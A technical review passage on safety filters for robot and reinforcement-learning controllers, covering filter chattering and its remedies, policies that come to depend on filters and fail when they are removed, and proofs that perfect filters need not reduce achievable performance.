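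The action is therefore slightly out of date by the end of the step. If K bounds how sharply the executed action varies with the state, and M bounds the action's effect on db/dt, then the error in db/dt is at most K·M times the distance above. The designer can allow for this error by shrinking the safe set, so that the filter keeps b above a margin d instead of above zero. This gives a reserve of αd. The error stays within the reserve if

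Δt ≤ (1/L)·ln(1 + αdL/(K·M·F)).

For the simulated system with two barrier functions, 10,000 updates a second required margins of only 0.0002 and 0.0007. At 100 updates a second, the required margins were so large that in some states no action satisfied all the constraints. Yet the same filter worked in simulation at that rate with no margin, so the bound is very conservative. The flights, at 60 updates a second, also lacked the guarantee that these margins provide.

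The formula also shows why a chattering filter is hard to certify. Its executed action changes sharply between neighbouring states, which makes K very large. For the single barrier function, Brunke and colleagues found no margin large enough.

### What the remedies cost

Adding a second barrier function makes the filter harder to design. The designer has to find several functions that together cover most of the original safe set, and then check that in every state some action satisfies all their constraints. For most systems this check relies on sampling many states, which can miss a state where no such action exists.

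The 2024 study tested three other remedies in flight. The simplest adds a term to the filter's objective that pulls the executed action towards a safe backup, with a weight that grows as the action's effect on b shrinks. With hovering as the backup, the thrust stayed between 0.16% below and 2% above the hovering level, and the quadrotor stayed in the safe set. But the term's weight depends only on speed, so the filter also overrides safe actions whenever the quadrotor is nearly stationary, however far it is from the floor. The backup must also be able to move the system away from the inactive states, or the filter will keep using it indefinitely.

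Another remedy is to move the inactive states to where the controller's proposals are safe. When Brunke and colleagues rotated the ellipse by 30 degrees, the quadrotor passed through the inactive states early, while the proposals were still safe, and then hovered without chattering. This remedy requires knowing where the controller can be trusted, and the filter may no longer be able to enforce the set after it is rotated.

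They also replaced the ellipse with a smaller set that had five flat sides, none of them parallel to the direction in which the action pushes. The chattering stopped. The quadrotor briefly left the smaller set but never left the ellipse. However, the smaller set excluded a large part of the states the ellipse had allowed.

In a simplex filter, a designer can blend the two controllers instead of switching between them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter for the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet, that mixes the pilot's or autopilot's command with a backup command. The proportions vary continuously with the barrier function. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) proposed a similar mixture and notes that the safe component isn't strictly needed while the main controller is still allowed to act. Blending therefore changes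 some actions that were already safe.

Smoothing the executed action to stop the chattering can disable the filter. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) tested a design that smoothed the action outside the safety constraint. This put an extra stage between the action and b, so the action disappeared from the constraint in every state, much as it does for the cart at v = 0. The chattering stopped, but every run was unsafe, and the system went an average of 176 metres past the boundary.

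*Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) avoids this by treating the smoothed action as part of the state and differentiating the constraint once more, so that the filter regains control. In simulations of a vehicle driving around an obstacle, this produced smoother steering than an ordinary filter. Adding a penalty on changes in the action achieved little, and from one starting direction it left the filter with no solution. The paper's design has more parameters to tune, and its guarantee assumes that all the constraints can always be satisfied together. Small oscillations may remain.

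A predictive filter can reduce chattering by taking later corrections into account when it chooses the current one. The standard version plans many steps but minimises only the first correction. It therefore lets the system come very close to the boundary before correcting sharply, and the controller then heads for the boundary again. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) proposes minimising a weighted sum of the corrections over several steps, so that the filter makes small early corrections to avoid large later ones.

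The test used a Crazyflie 2.0 whose controller tried to fly 1.5 metres to either side of the centre, while the filter allowed only 0.75 metres. The action was a target position for the quadrotor. The table gives averages over five flights with each filter.

| Measure | No filter | One-step filter | One-step filter with a penalty on changes | Ten-step filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of the action | 2.59 | 30.26 | 15.86 | 6.18 |
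| Overall size of corrections | none | 2.96 | 2.67 | 2.03 |
| Largest correction (metres) | none | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Steps with a correction, out of 497 | none | 76 | 299 | 194 |

Near the boundary, the quadrotor's swings shrank from 16.3 centimetres with the one-step filter to 3.6 centimetres with the ten-step filter. But the ten-step filter intervened more than twice as often, and it no longer picks the safe action closest to the current proposal. In separate simulations, it took about 60% longer to compute. The penalty on changes led to even more interventions, because it smooths rapid actions even when they are safe.

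### Faults of the filter and of the controller

In the 2024 flights, the controller's proposal never changed, so all the variation in thrust came from the filter. Changing the filter's objective or its safe set was enough to reduce or stop the chattering. The same is true of the cart with too long a time step. These faults are in the filter's design and can appear with any controller that pushes towards the boundary.

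The one-step predictive filter's chattering depends more on how the filter and controller interact. It occurred even in a simulation where the filter had a very accurate model of the system. The filter made the smallest immediate correction, as its designers intended, while the controller kept steering for a target beyond the limit. The ten-step filter chatters less because it simulates what the controller will propose next. It therefore needs a controller it can query, so it can't be used with a human pilot unless the designer substitutes a model of the pilot.

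*Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) points out that engineers usually derive the safety constraint without considering the controller. The filter can then change the system's behaviour enough to make it less robust and perform worse than it would with the controller alone.

The alternative is to adapt the controller to the filter. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) constructs a linear controller that satisfies the constraint in every state, so the filter never acts. But an aggressively tuned barrier can require an equally aggressive controller. Engineers can instead train a learned policy with the filter in place, which can reduce chattering but may leave the policy dependent on the filter.

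## A drone and a docking spacecraft that fail when the filter is switched off

A policy trained with a safety filter usually works well while the filter is on. Two earlier studies systematically retested such policies with the filter off, one using a simulated spacecraft in 2022 and the other a drone in 2024. In both, some policies that had done well with the filter mostly failed without it. The drone study gives clearer evidence that training with the filter caused the failures.

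### How the drone policies learned

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie 2.0 around a three-dimensional figure-eight in five seconds. The policy set the thrust of the four rotors 50 times a second. At each of the 250 steps it earned a reward of exp(−2d²), where d is the drone's distance in metres from its target position on the path. A perfect flight scores 250, and a drone that is always half a metre off scores about 152. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so no policy could follow the path exactly without breaking them. There were also limits on speed, tilt and rate of rotation.

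The filter was a predictive one, and the learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from actions that the current policy has just chosen. The study made three changes to ordinary training:

- The filter corrected the policy's actions during training. The drone executed the corrected action, but PPO recorded the proposed one, because it works by adjusting the probabilities of the policy's own choices.
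- The reward included a correction penalty of weight λ, applied to the squared size of the correction.
- Every training flight began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. If it found none, the program drew another random starting state.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared policies trained with all three changes to policies trained with none. In some of the unfiltered runs, they deducted a fixed amount from the reward for each step on which the drone broke a limit. They trained each version five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run. They tested the finished policies from 100 safe starting states.

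### The drone with and without its filter

The table gives mean returns and their standard deviations. Input variation measures how sharply the executed thrust changed while the filter was on, so a high value indicates chattering or jerky flight.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Input variation, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no deduction | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 16.4 |
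| No filter, 0.1 deducted per violation | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 4.7 |
| Filter, λ = 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 9.4 |
| Filter, λ = 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 7.5 |
| Filter, λ = 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 3.8 |
| Filter, λ = 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 3.0 |

At λ = 0.1, the policy scored 212.6 with the filter and 11.2 without it. A drone could score 11.2 by following the path perfectly for less than a quarter of a second and then flying away. Policies that had never trained with the filter scored about 222 on their own, so the task was possible without it, but training with the filter had produced policies that could not do the task alone.

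Adding a filter can also hurt a policy trained without one. The policy trained with neither filter nor deduction lost about 22 points when the experimenters added the filter, and its input variation was the highest in the table. It had learned to fly a drone that executed every command as given, but the filter changed some of those commands.

With a large enough correction penalty, switching off the filter didn't lower the average return. At λ = 10, the average was 210.7 with and without the filter, but the spread rose from 14 to 50 without it. This could happen if about one flight in twenty failed almost completely while the others scored about 222. The equal averages therefore don't mean that every policy flew equally well from every start.

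In testing, no policy broke a limit with the filter on, but every version did with it off, including those trained with λ = 10 and λ = 100. A larger λ led to fewer violations. A policy can keep its whole return without the filter and still be unsafe, because the return measures only how closely the drone follows the path, and part of the path lies outside the limits.

In theory, any positive λ should be enough. A policy that proposes an unsafe action is penalized and still gets the corrected action, so it would do better to propose the corrected action itself. In practice, the trained policy still proposes some unsafe actions, likely because the penalty is squared. Halving a correction cuts its penalty to a quarter, so the last small corrections add almost no penalty. The effect of λ also depends on the units of the action and the size of the reward, so the value of 10 wouldn't carry over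 to another machine.

The penalty also made the flights smoother. Input variation fell from 9.4 at λ = 0.1 to 3.8 at λ = 10, because a policy that rarely proposes unsafe actions gives the filter less to correct. At λ = 100, input variation fell a little further, but the return dropped by about eight points.

The filter had clear benefits during training. With neither the filter nor the deduction, the drone broke a limit on 82.8% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% with all three changes. The remaining violations came from limits that the designers had softened so that the filter always had a solution. Policies trained with corrected actions and safe starts also passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than standard training, but each step took about five times as long to compute.

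The real flights used a simpler task. The drone flew a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, for a maximum return of 375, and the policy set its roll and pitch. After training in simulation, each version flew five times. The policy trained with neither the filter nor a deduction for violations scored 263.5, and the three filter-trained versions scored between 305.5 and 316.1. A policy trained without the filter but with a deduction of 1 per violation scored 311.7, close to the best of these. It also had the lowest input variation, at 143.8, compared with 154.0 for the filter-trained policy with λ = 10. These flights support training a policy for the system it will run on, though the deduction alone gave most of the gain without the filter in training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report no returns for real flights with the filter off, so their evidence of dependence comes from simulation.

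### A spacecraft that leaves the braking to the filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents, ten seeds for each of 88 settings. Run-time assurance is a general term for systems that monitor a controller and intervene to keep it safe. To test whether the agents depended on the filter, they ran each trained policy 100 times, with the filter on and with it off, and looked for a large drop in return and success when it was off.

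In the docking task, a spacecraft starts at rest between 100 and 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for each metre of distance, or about 0.41 at 100 metres. The agent gains one point for docking, loses one for crashing, and gains a little for getting closer. It loses nothing for exceeding the speed limit unless the designer adds a penalty.

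In the two-dimensional version, PPO agents trained with one kind of simplex filter docked in 92% of runs with the filter on and 34% with it off. Training had not penalized them for the filter's interventions, and in effect they relied on it to brake as they flew at the target. With the filter off, they exceeded the speed limit on an average of 148 steps per run, and the average run lasted 176 steps, compared with 483 with the filter on.

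Hamilton and colleagues also trained agents that lost 0.001 points for every step on which the filter intervened. Unlike the drone's correction penalty, this deduction was the same for small and large corrections. In two-dimensional docking, the deduction reduced the agents' dependence on the filter but didn't remove it. These agents docked in 73% of runs with the filter and 46% without it.

In other tasks, the agents did not come to depend on the filter. PPO agents that had to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright never failed with the filter on or off, with or without the penalty. In three-dimensional docking with the penalty, they docked in 89% of runs with the filter and 92% without it. The filter never intervened on the finished pendulum policies, and it intervened on only one step in 1,000 runs of the three-dimensional docking policies. The pendulum's reward is highest when it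 stands still and upright, far from the limit, so an agent that pursues the reward also stays safe.

Pendulum agents did come to depend on the filter under one other training method, in which PPO recorded the filter's action as if the policy had chosen it. With the filter on, these agents lasted the full 200 steps, but the filter intervened on about 28 of them. With the filter off, they lasted 65 steps on average. In the docking task, agents trained this way almost never docked, which supports the drone study's choice to record the action the policy proposed.

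### What the drop in success measures

In two-dimensional docking, Hamilton and colleagues also trained agents with no filter and no penalty for speeding. In tests, these agents docked in 73% of runs with the filter and 27% without it. Even though they had never trained with a filter, their drop was nearly as large as the one from 92% to 34% among agents that had. When tested without the filter, they did slightly worse than the agents trained with it.

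This undermines the study's claim that dependence can form only in agents trained with the filter. A drop in success when the filter is switched off shows that a policy needs the filter, but showing that training created the need requires a comparison with a policy that never had the filter. In the drone study, that comparison was 222 against 11, which points clearly to the filter as the cause. In two-dimensional docking, it was 27% against 34%, which suggests that the fault was instead a reward with no penalty for speeding. Agents trained without a filter but with a speeding penalty docked in 91% of runs with the filter and 93% without it, and exceeded the speed limit on about one step per run.

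Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence is partly a matter of chance, because only some seeds in a given setting produced dependent agents. They infer this from the larger standard deviations when the filter is off. That inference doesn't work for success, because each run either succeeds or fails. A success rate of 34% has a standard deviation of √(0.34 × 0.66) = 0.47, the value they report, regardless of how the successes are distributed across seeds. The spread in return is more informative. It rose from 0.39 with the filter to 15.39 without it, which is consistent with large differences between seeds but could also come from differences between runs of the same policy.

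The study also found dependence more often with PPO than with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and rewards varied behaviour. But the SAC agents almost never docked, with or without a filter, so the docking results provide little evidence about SAC.

### Is minimal correction to blame?

The 34% result came from a simplex filter, so agents can become dependent on a filter even when its corrections aren't minimal. The study also offers some evidence on whether minimal correction makes dependence worse, because it trained agents behind both simplex and minimally correcting filters. It tested an explicit and an implicit version of each. The explicit version checks a formula for the safe set, while the implicit version simulates the backup controller to see whether that controller could still keep the spacecraft safe. The table shows how often the PPO agents docked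 in two dimensions.

| Filter in training | No penalty: on | No penalty: off | Penalty: on | Penalty: off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| Implicit simplex | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| Explicit minimal-correction | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
| Implicit minimal-correction | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |

Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit simplex filter for training. They reason that because it intervenes only at the last moment, the agent can explore freely and collect more varied experience. A minimal-correction filter steers the agent away from the boundary earlier and produces many similar examples.

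Other docking data also support the idea that minimal-correction filters make dependence harder to avoid. Agents trained without a filter but with a speeding penalty exceeded the limit on only about one step per run. When the experimenters tested these agents with filters added, the explicit simplex filter intervened on about one step per run and the explicit minimal-correction filter on 135. The minimal-correction filter acts early, so it corrects even careful agents. An agent trained behind it has little chance of avoiding corrections altogether, and 135 corrections subtract only 0.135 points, while docking earns a full point. Agents trained behind this filter with the penalty still drew 199 corrections per run. When the filter was removed, they exceeded the speed limit on 153 steps per run, compared with about one for agents trained behind the explicit simplex filter.

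But the results in the table don't divide cleanly between the two kinds of filter. Among agents trained with the penalty, those that trained with the implicit simplex filter had the lowest success rate without a filter. Agents trained with the explicit simplex filter and no penalty docked in 83% of runs with the filter off, but they exceeded the speed limit on 155 of about 230 steps. The explicit filters are easiest to compare in three dimensions, where agents trained with the penalty docked in about 90% of runs without the filter, whichever kind they had trained with.

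The explicit simplex filter may also have had an accidental advantage, because it did not reliably enforce the speed limit. With this filter on, agents trained without the penalty had an average return of −22.5. Only the deduction for speeding, at least 0.1 per step, could make the return so low, so the spacecraft must have exceeded the limit many times. If agents trained with the penalty also received this deduction, as the study's list of rewards implies, they would have learned from it not to speed. With a filter that held the limit, they would have received only the much smaller deduction for interventions. Agents trained with the penalty still depended on the implicit simplex filter in two dimensions, where it held the limit, but not in three, where it sometimes failed to.

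The leak doesn't explain everything, because the minimal-correction filters also leaked in two dimensions, and agents trained with them remained partly dependent on them. Still, the leak makes it too early to reject minimal correction in general. To settle the question, an experiment would need filters that all enforce the same limit and a penalty that depends on the size of the correction.

### Policies trained to do without the filter

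Later work has mostly tried to make the filter removable. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to cross a room with obstacles, with a barrier filter correcting its unsafe actions. They added a penalty that grows with how far the proposed action breaks the barrier condition and how much the filter has to change that action. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random test rooms.

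| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | not reported | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Policies trained with the filter alone again came to depend on it, and did worse without it than policies that had never had one. Adding the penalty prevented most of the drop, but the penalty alone did almost as well, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points is within the noise for 1,000 rooms. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. It made somewhat more difference when the experimenters disturbed the robot's motion at random. Policies trained with both then succeeded in 91.7% of rooms with the filter switched off, against 87.6% for those trained with the penalty alone.

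Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with both the filter and the penalty. With no filter running, it walked around obstacles even when its operator's commands would have taken it into them, and it climbed steps 30 centimetres high.

The penalty worked less well for teams of robots. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, had a practical reason to remove the filter. A filter for a whole team needs every robot's state and proposed action, and with 20 robots, computing it took 16.9 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control period, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for a robot's own policy.

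In the hardest setting Gadipudi and colleagues tested, three robots controlled their own acceleration and had to cross paths among four obstacles. After training with SAC behind a barrier filter, all the robots reached their goals without the filter, but 98.3% of episodes included a collision. Adding the penalty of Yang and colleagues reduced this to 44%, but only 11% of the robots then reached their goals, and few did so even with the filter back on. The penalty discourages approaching any obstacle, and a robot can't get through a crowd without approaching one. Gadipudi and colleagues used SAC, while Yang and colleagues had used PPO, so the algorithm may explain part of the difference in results.

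The paper's own method teaches the policy to imitate the filter. The policy learns only from executed actions, partly because corrections hide the consequences of unsafe proposals. This change alone reduced collisions to 8% in the same setting, but with 16 robots every episode still included a collision. The filter had prevented near-collisions so well that the training data contained hardly any. The method therefore also generates artificial states in which robots are close to an obstacle or each other and moving closer. The filter computes a safe action for each state, and the policy learns to copy it without any robot having to enter that state.

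The resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter when each robot sensed only its surroundings. The experimenters then tested these policies, and versions that observed the whole scene, on real Crazyflie drones. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact.

They also prove a limit on how far such a policy can take a robot outside the safe set. For robots that set their own velocity, suppose the policy never makes b fall more than ν faster than the filter would allow. If the robot starts inside the safe set and the time step is short enough, b never falls below −ν/α. For the cart with α = 2, a policy that is always 0.1 too fast takes it at most 0.05 past the wall, the same distance as the cart that ignored a draught of 0.1. A designer can allow for this with a margin, but it is hard to know ν for every state the robot will meet. Their bound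 on the probability of a collision assumes that the artificial and recorded states cover those that occur in use. In randomly arranged teams of 20, far from the three-robot training case, 3.3% of episodes included a collision.

### Whether dependence is a fault

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that dependence on the filter "is not a problem" if the filter stays on. Two recent designs deliberately keep it on after training. *FAITH* (2026) adds no safety term to the task reward and relies on a learned filter for safety. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it "critical" to use the same filter in training and in deployment, because the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. A score with the filter off measures such systems in a condition they are not meant to run in.

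This is a reasonable position, but the drone results suggest that a policy can perform well without depending much on the filter. The best return with the filter on was 214.1, at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it was 210.7, a difference much smaller than the spread between flights. The λ = 10 policy also flew more smoothly and could usually follow the path without the filter. A team that never plans to remove the filter may still want such a policy in case the filter is ever off.

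The policy's own behavior matters if the filter fails, even briefly. Suppose the filter on the cart described earlier stops working after one second, when the cart is 0.068 from the wall. If the policy always proposes a speed of 3, the cart hits the wall 0.023 seconds later. If the policy has learned to propose the filter's own limit, the cart is moving at 0.14 and would slow down further as it approached the wall.

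A filter can also make the wrong corrections even while it is running. Yang and colleagues removed the filter from their humanoid partly because errors in the robot's estimate of its own state make a filter hard to use on real hardware. A policy that depends on the filter adds no protection against such errors, but an independent policy might. It still relies on the same sensors, though, and can fail for the same reason.

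A policy that rarely triggers the filter in familiar conditions may trigger it often in new ones. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. A simplex filter replaced any choice that would take the system too far from balance, and the policy lost 100 points each time. On a cart balancing a pole, the best policies averaged one intervention in about 2,500 decisions. When they reduced the mass by 30% without updating the filter or the policy, the filter intervened on 13.91% of decisions. Every run remained stable, but the average wait between actions fell by 37%.

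Haroon and colleagues trained new policies without the filter rather than switching it off after training. On three simulated systems, policies trained with the filter waited 1.27 to 1.84 times as long between actions as those trained without it. This shows that the filter helped the policies learn, but doesn't test whether they depended on it. The change in mass is more informative about dependence, since it shows that a low rate of intervention in normal conditions isn't enough to justify removing a filter. Training on masses that varied at random by up to 40% eliminated the sensitivity to mass with almost no loss of normal performance.

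## Safety Gymnasium and the proof that a filter need not cost performance

A robot that learns by trial and error can damage itself, and a safety filter lets it learn without the dangerous errors. Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that such a filter need not reduce performance. If the filter is permissive enough, the best policy trained with it performs as well as the best safe policy of any kind. Many researchers have assumed that filters do reduce performance, because a policy that can't try everything might never find the best way to do its task.

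### The perfect filter

Oh and colleagues begin with the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. From any state outside this set, every policy has some chance of eventually failing. The car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is outside it. From a state in the set, an action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in the set.

A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and passes every safe action unchanged. Suppose the cart from the earlier examples has a top speed of 3 and updates its speed every 0.1 seconds. It can stop at any update, so its largest safe set includes every position up to the wall at x = 1. At x = 0.5, one step at top speed takes the cart only to 0.8, so a perfect filter would allow full speed. The barrier filter with α = 2 would cut the speed to 1. That filter is safe but not perfect, because it also restricts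 actions that would keep the cart in the safe set. With α = 10, the barrier filter would be perfect for this cart.

The definition doesn't specify which safe action should replace an unsafe one. At x = 0.9, a perfect filter could reduce a proposed speed of 3 to 1, or it could send the cart backwards at full speed. A perfect filter therefore doesn't have to be minimally invasive, and a simplex filter is perfect if it switches only when the proposed action would take the system out of the largest safe set.

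### Why the best return is the same

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action a in state s, the system executes the filtered action φ(s, a), and the proposed action affects the next state and reward only through φ(s, a). They prove three things about learning in this filtered environment.

Learning is safe if every training episode starts in the largest safe set. By definition, the filter keeps the system in that set, however bad the current policy is.

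Learning also converges with the filter on whenever it would have converged without it, provided the conditions of the convergence proof, such as enough exploration, still hold. The filter never changes, so the filtered environment is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with fixed rules, and existing convergence proofs apply to it.

The third claim is that if a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return any safe policy could achieve.

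To see why, let V(s) be the best expected return from state s. Without a filter, but with the policy restricted to safe actions, V satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [r(s, a) + γ·E V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the possible next states. In the filtered environment, the policy can propose anything, and the equation becomes

V(s) = max over all actions a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E V(s′)],

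where s′ now follows from φ(s, a). A perfect filter outputs only safe actions, and it can output any of them, because a policy gets a safe action executed simply by proposing it. Both maxima therefore range over the same executed actions, and the two equations are the same. Because γ is below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the best returns are equal from every starting state in the set.

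This argument holds however badly the filter chooses the replacement action, because the policy can avoid it by proposing the best safe action itself.

### The simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The robot was a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle and again had to stay inside a wall.

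They first trained a fallback policy to keep the car safe and a network to estimate how safe each state is, then built two filters from them. The value-based filter uses the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action if the car comes almost to a stop without a violation. Because a stationary car is safe in these tasks, this check is reliable even if the network is wrong. Both filters replace a rejected action with the fallback policy's action, so they are simplex filters.

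Oh and colleagues trained the task policies with SAC. For comparison, they also trained SAC with no filter, ending each episode at the first violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep the expected number of violations within a set limit. They ran each method with five seeds for the same number of steps, 100,000 for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

With the rollout-based filter, the car committed no violations in either task during training. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either method without a filter. In Goal, both filtered policies matched the returns of plain SAC, and CPO caught up only after much longer training. In Circle, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter learned faster and reached a higher return than every other method. Oh and colleagues suggest that pursuing speed near the wall leads to many crashes, so a filter that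 prevents them gives the policy more useful experience to learn from.

These results support the claim that filtering need not reduce performance, but they compare the filtered policies with other algorithms, not with the best possible safe policy. The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training. The fallback had already trained for two million steps, 20 times as many as the Goal policy. This extra training is easy to run in a simulator, and engineers can reuse the filter for other tasks, but on a real robot the earlier stage would need safeguards too.

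### Filters that are too strict or too loose

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which engineers can rarely build. A filter that is too strict still keeps the system safe, but it lowers the highest return that any amount of training can achieve. Suppose the cart starts at x = 0.4 and earns one point for reaching x = 0.99, and the point loses 1% of its value with every step. The cart arrives in two steps and earns 0.98 with the perfect filter, but needs 19 steps and earns 0.83 with the barrier filter at α = 2.

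*FAITH* measured both kinds of error on a simulated mass whose acceleration the policy controls. The mass had to stay within one unit of the centre, but the reward was highest two units away, so the best safe policy stays at the limit. The optimal controller scored −219.37, and a policy trained behind an exact barrier function scored almost the same, −219.40, as the theorem predicts. The experimenters also trained policies behind barrier filters that treated the mass as though it could change its speed instantly. With a gain of 0.5, the policy scored −241.39 and stayed safe in 99.95% of the episodes that began in states where safety was possible. With a gain of 3, it scored −187.46 but violated the limit in all of these episodes.

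A filter that works in testing can also fail in conditions its designers didn't plan for. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out that the filter keeps acting in such conditions, although its guarantee no longer holds.

Even with a perfect filter, the theorem covers only what training can eventually reach, not how long it takes or whether a particular run gets there. It also assumes that the filter stays on. Both limits matter because a filter hides differences between proposed actions.

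### Many proposals, one executed action

Suppose the action is a single number, the filter limits it to 1, and the reward is −(u − 0.5)², where u is the executed action. The best action is 0.5, which is safe. Whether a policy proposes 1.1 or 5, the executed action is 1 and the reward is −0.25. Reducing the proposal from 5 to 4.9 doesn't change the reward, so the reward gives no indication of which way to adjust the proposal.

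Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. When an action has several components, a minimally invasive filter maps all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to a flat constraint to the same executed action. Proposals that differ along the constraint still lead to different actions. At a corner where two constraints meet, the filter maps a wedge of proposals to one action. A simplex filter removes even more of the differences between proposals, since in any given state it replaces every unsafe proposal with the same backup action.

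The theorem does not rule out filter dependence, because of aliasing. If the reward were instead highest at 2, the best safe action would be 1, and proposals of 1, 1.1 and 5 would all be optimal in the filtered environment. A policy that always proposes 5 would satisfy the theorem as well as one that always proposes 1, but only the second would be safe without the filter. The proof is therefore consistent with the drone and spacecraft policies failing without their filters.

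A correction penalty gives the proposals different scores. With λ = 0.1 and a squared correction, and the reward again highest at 0.5, a proposal of 1.1 scores −0.251 and a proposal of 5 scores −1.85, so training can now favor smaller proposals. But the slope of this penalty falls to zero at the limit, so in this one-step example the penalty can bring the proposal down to 1 but not past it. To find the better action at 0.5, the policy also has to try some actions below 1.

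Aliasing may not be the only reason that policies fail without a filter. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the collisions among their SAC-trained robots to aliasing, because SAC can overvalue unsafe proposals whose consequences the filter prevented. But when they kept SAC and also trained the policies to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states, the three robots no longer collided. In teams of 16, a size the policies had never trained in, 13% of episodes included a collision, compared with 7% for the full method, which learns only from executed actions. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating the filter. This training adds dangerous states that were missing from the data, and gives the policy a definite action to copy where aliasing has made the reward flat.

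### Filtering the environment or the policy

Engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment or as the last step of the policy. In the first case, as in the proof by Oh and colleagues, the learning algorithm receives the proposed action and its outcome. In the second, the algorithm treats the executed action as the policy's output and calculates how changing the proposed action would change the executed one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way, but training can go differently.

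The difference appears in algorithms that use a critic, a second network that predicts the future return of each action. The policy learns by shifting its action in the direction that raises this prediction. If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic predicts the same return for 1.1 and 5, because the filter changes both to 1, so the critic's slope there is zero. If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only the executed action and can correctly predict a higher return for an action below 1. But changing the proposal from 5 to 4.9 leaves the executed action at 1, so the filter's slope is zero and the policy again gets no signal about which way to shift.

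In practice, the environment version has an accidental advantage. A critic trained on limited data is never exact, so its prediction may still slope a little where the true return is flat, whereas the filter's slope there is exactly zero.

Markgraf and colleagues compared the two versions on balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles, and managing a building's battery and heat pump. They also tested three remedies. The one for the filter in the environment subtracts a correction penalty from the reward. The two for the filter in the policy either add the squared correction directly to the quantity that training minimises or train a second critic to predict the total future penalty. The table gives mean returns for TD3, an algorithm that picks one definite action in each state. For each remedy, it shows the best result from four values of λ, which makes the remedies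 look somewhat better than they would with a λ chosen in advance.

| Filter and remedy | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, no remedy | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Environment, penalty in the reward | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Policy, no remedy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| Policy, squared correction | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
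| Policy, second critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter in the policy without a remedy did much worse than putting it in the environment on every task except the pendulum. Adding a remedy made the policy version match or beat the environment version, but computation took about 3 to 12 times as long.

The squared correction depends only on the current step, so it can bring a proposal to the limit but not inside it. This suits the navigation task, where an obstacle always blocks the way and the best safe action is usually at the limit. The second critic also counts corrections that the current action will cause later, so it can favour actions well inside the limit. It did better on the other three tasks.

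Their results with A2C, an algorithm that samples its actions from a learned distribution, show how far a filtered policy can fall short of what its filter allows. With the pendulum filter and no remedy, A2C scored −177.1, and the filter intervened about 170 times per episode. Adding the squared correction with λ = 2 raised the score to −7.1, with about 12 interventions. The filter was the same in both cases, so training without the remedy had failed to find a good policy that the filter allowed. Placing the filter in the environment or in the policy made no difference for A2C, because its critic evaluates states, not actions.

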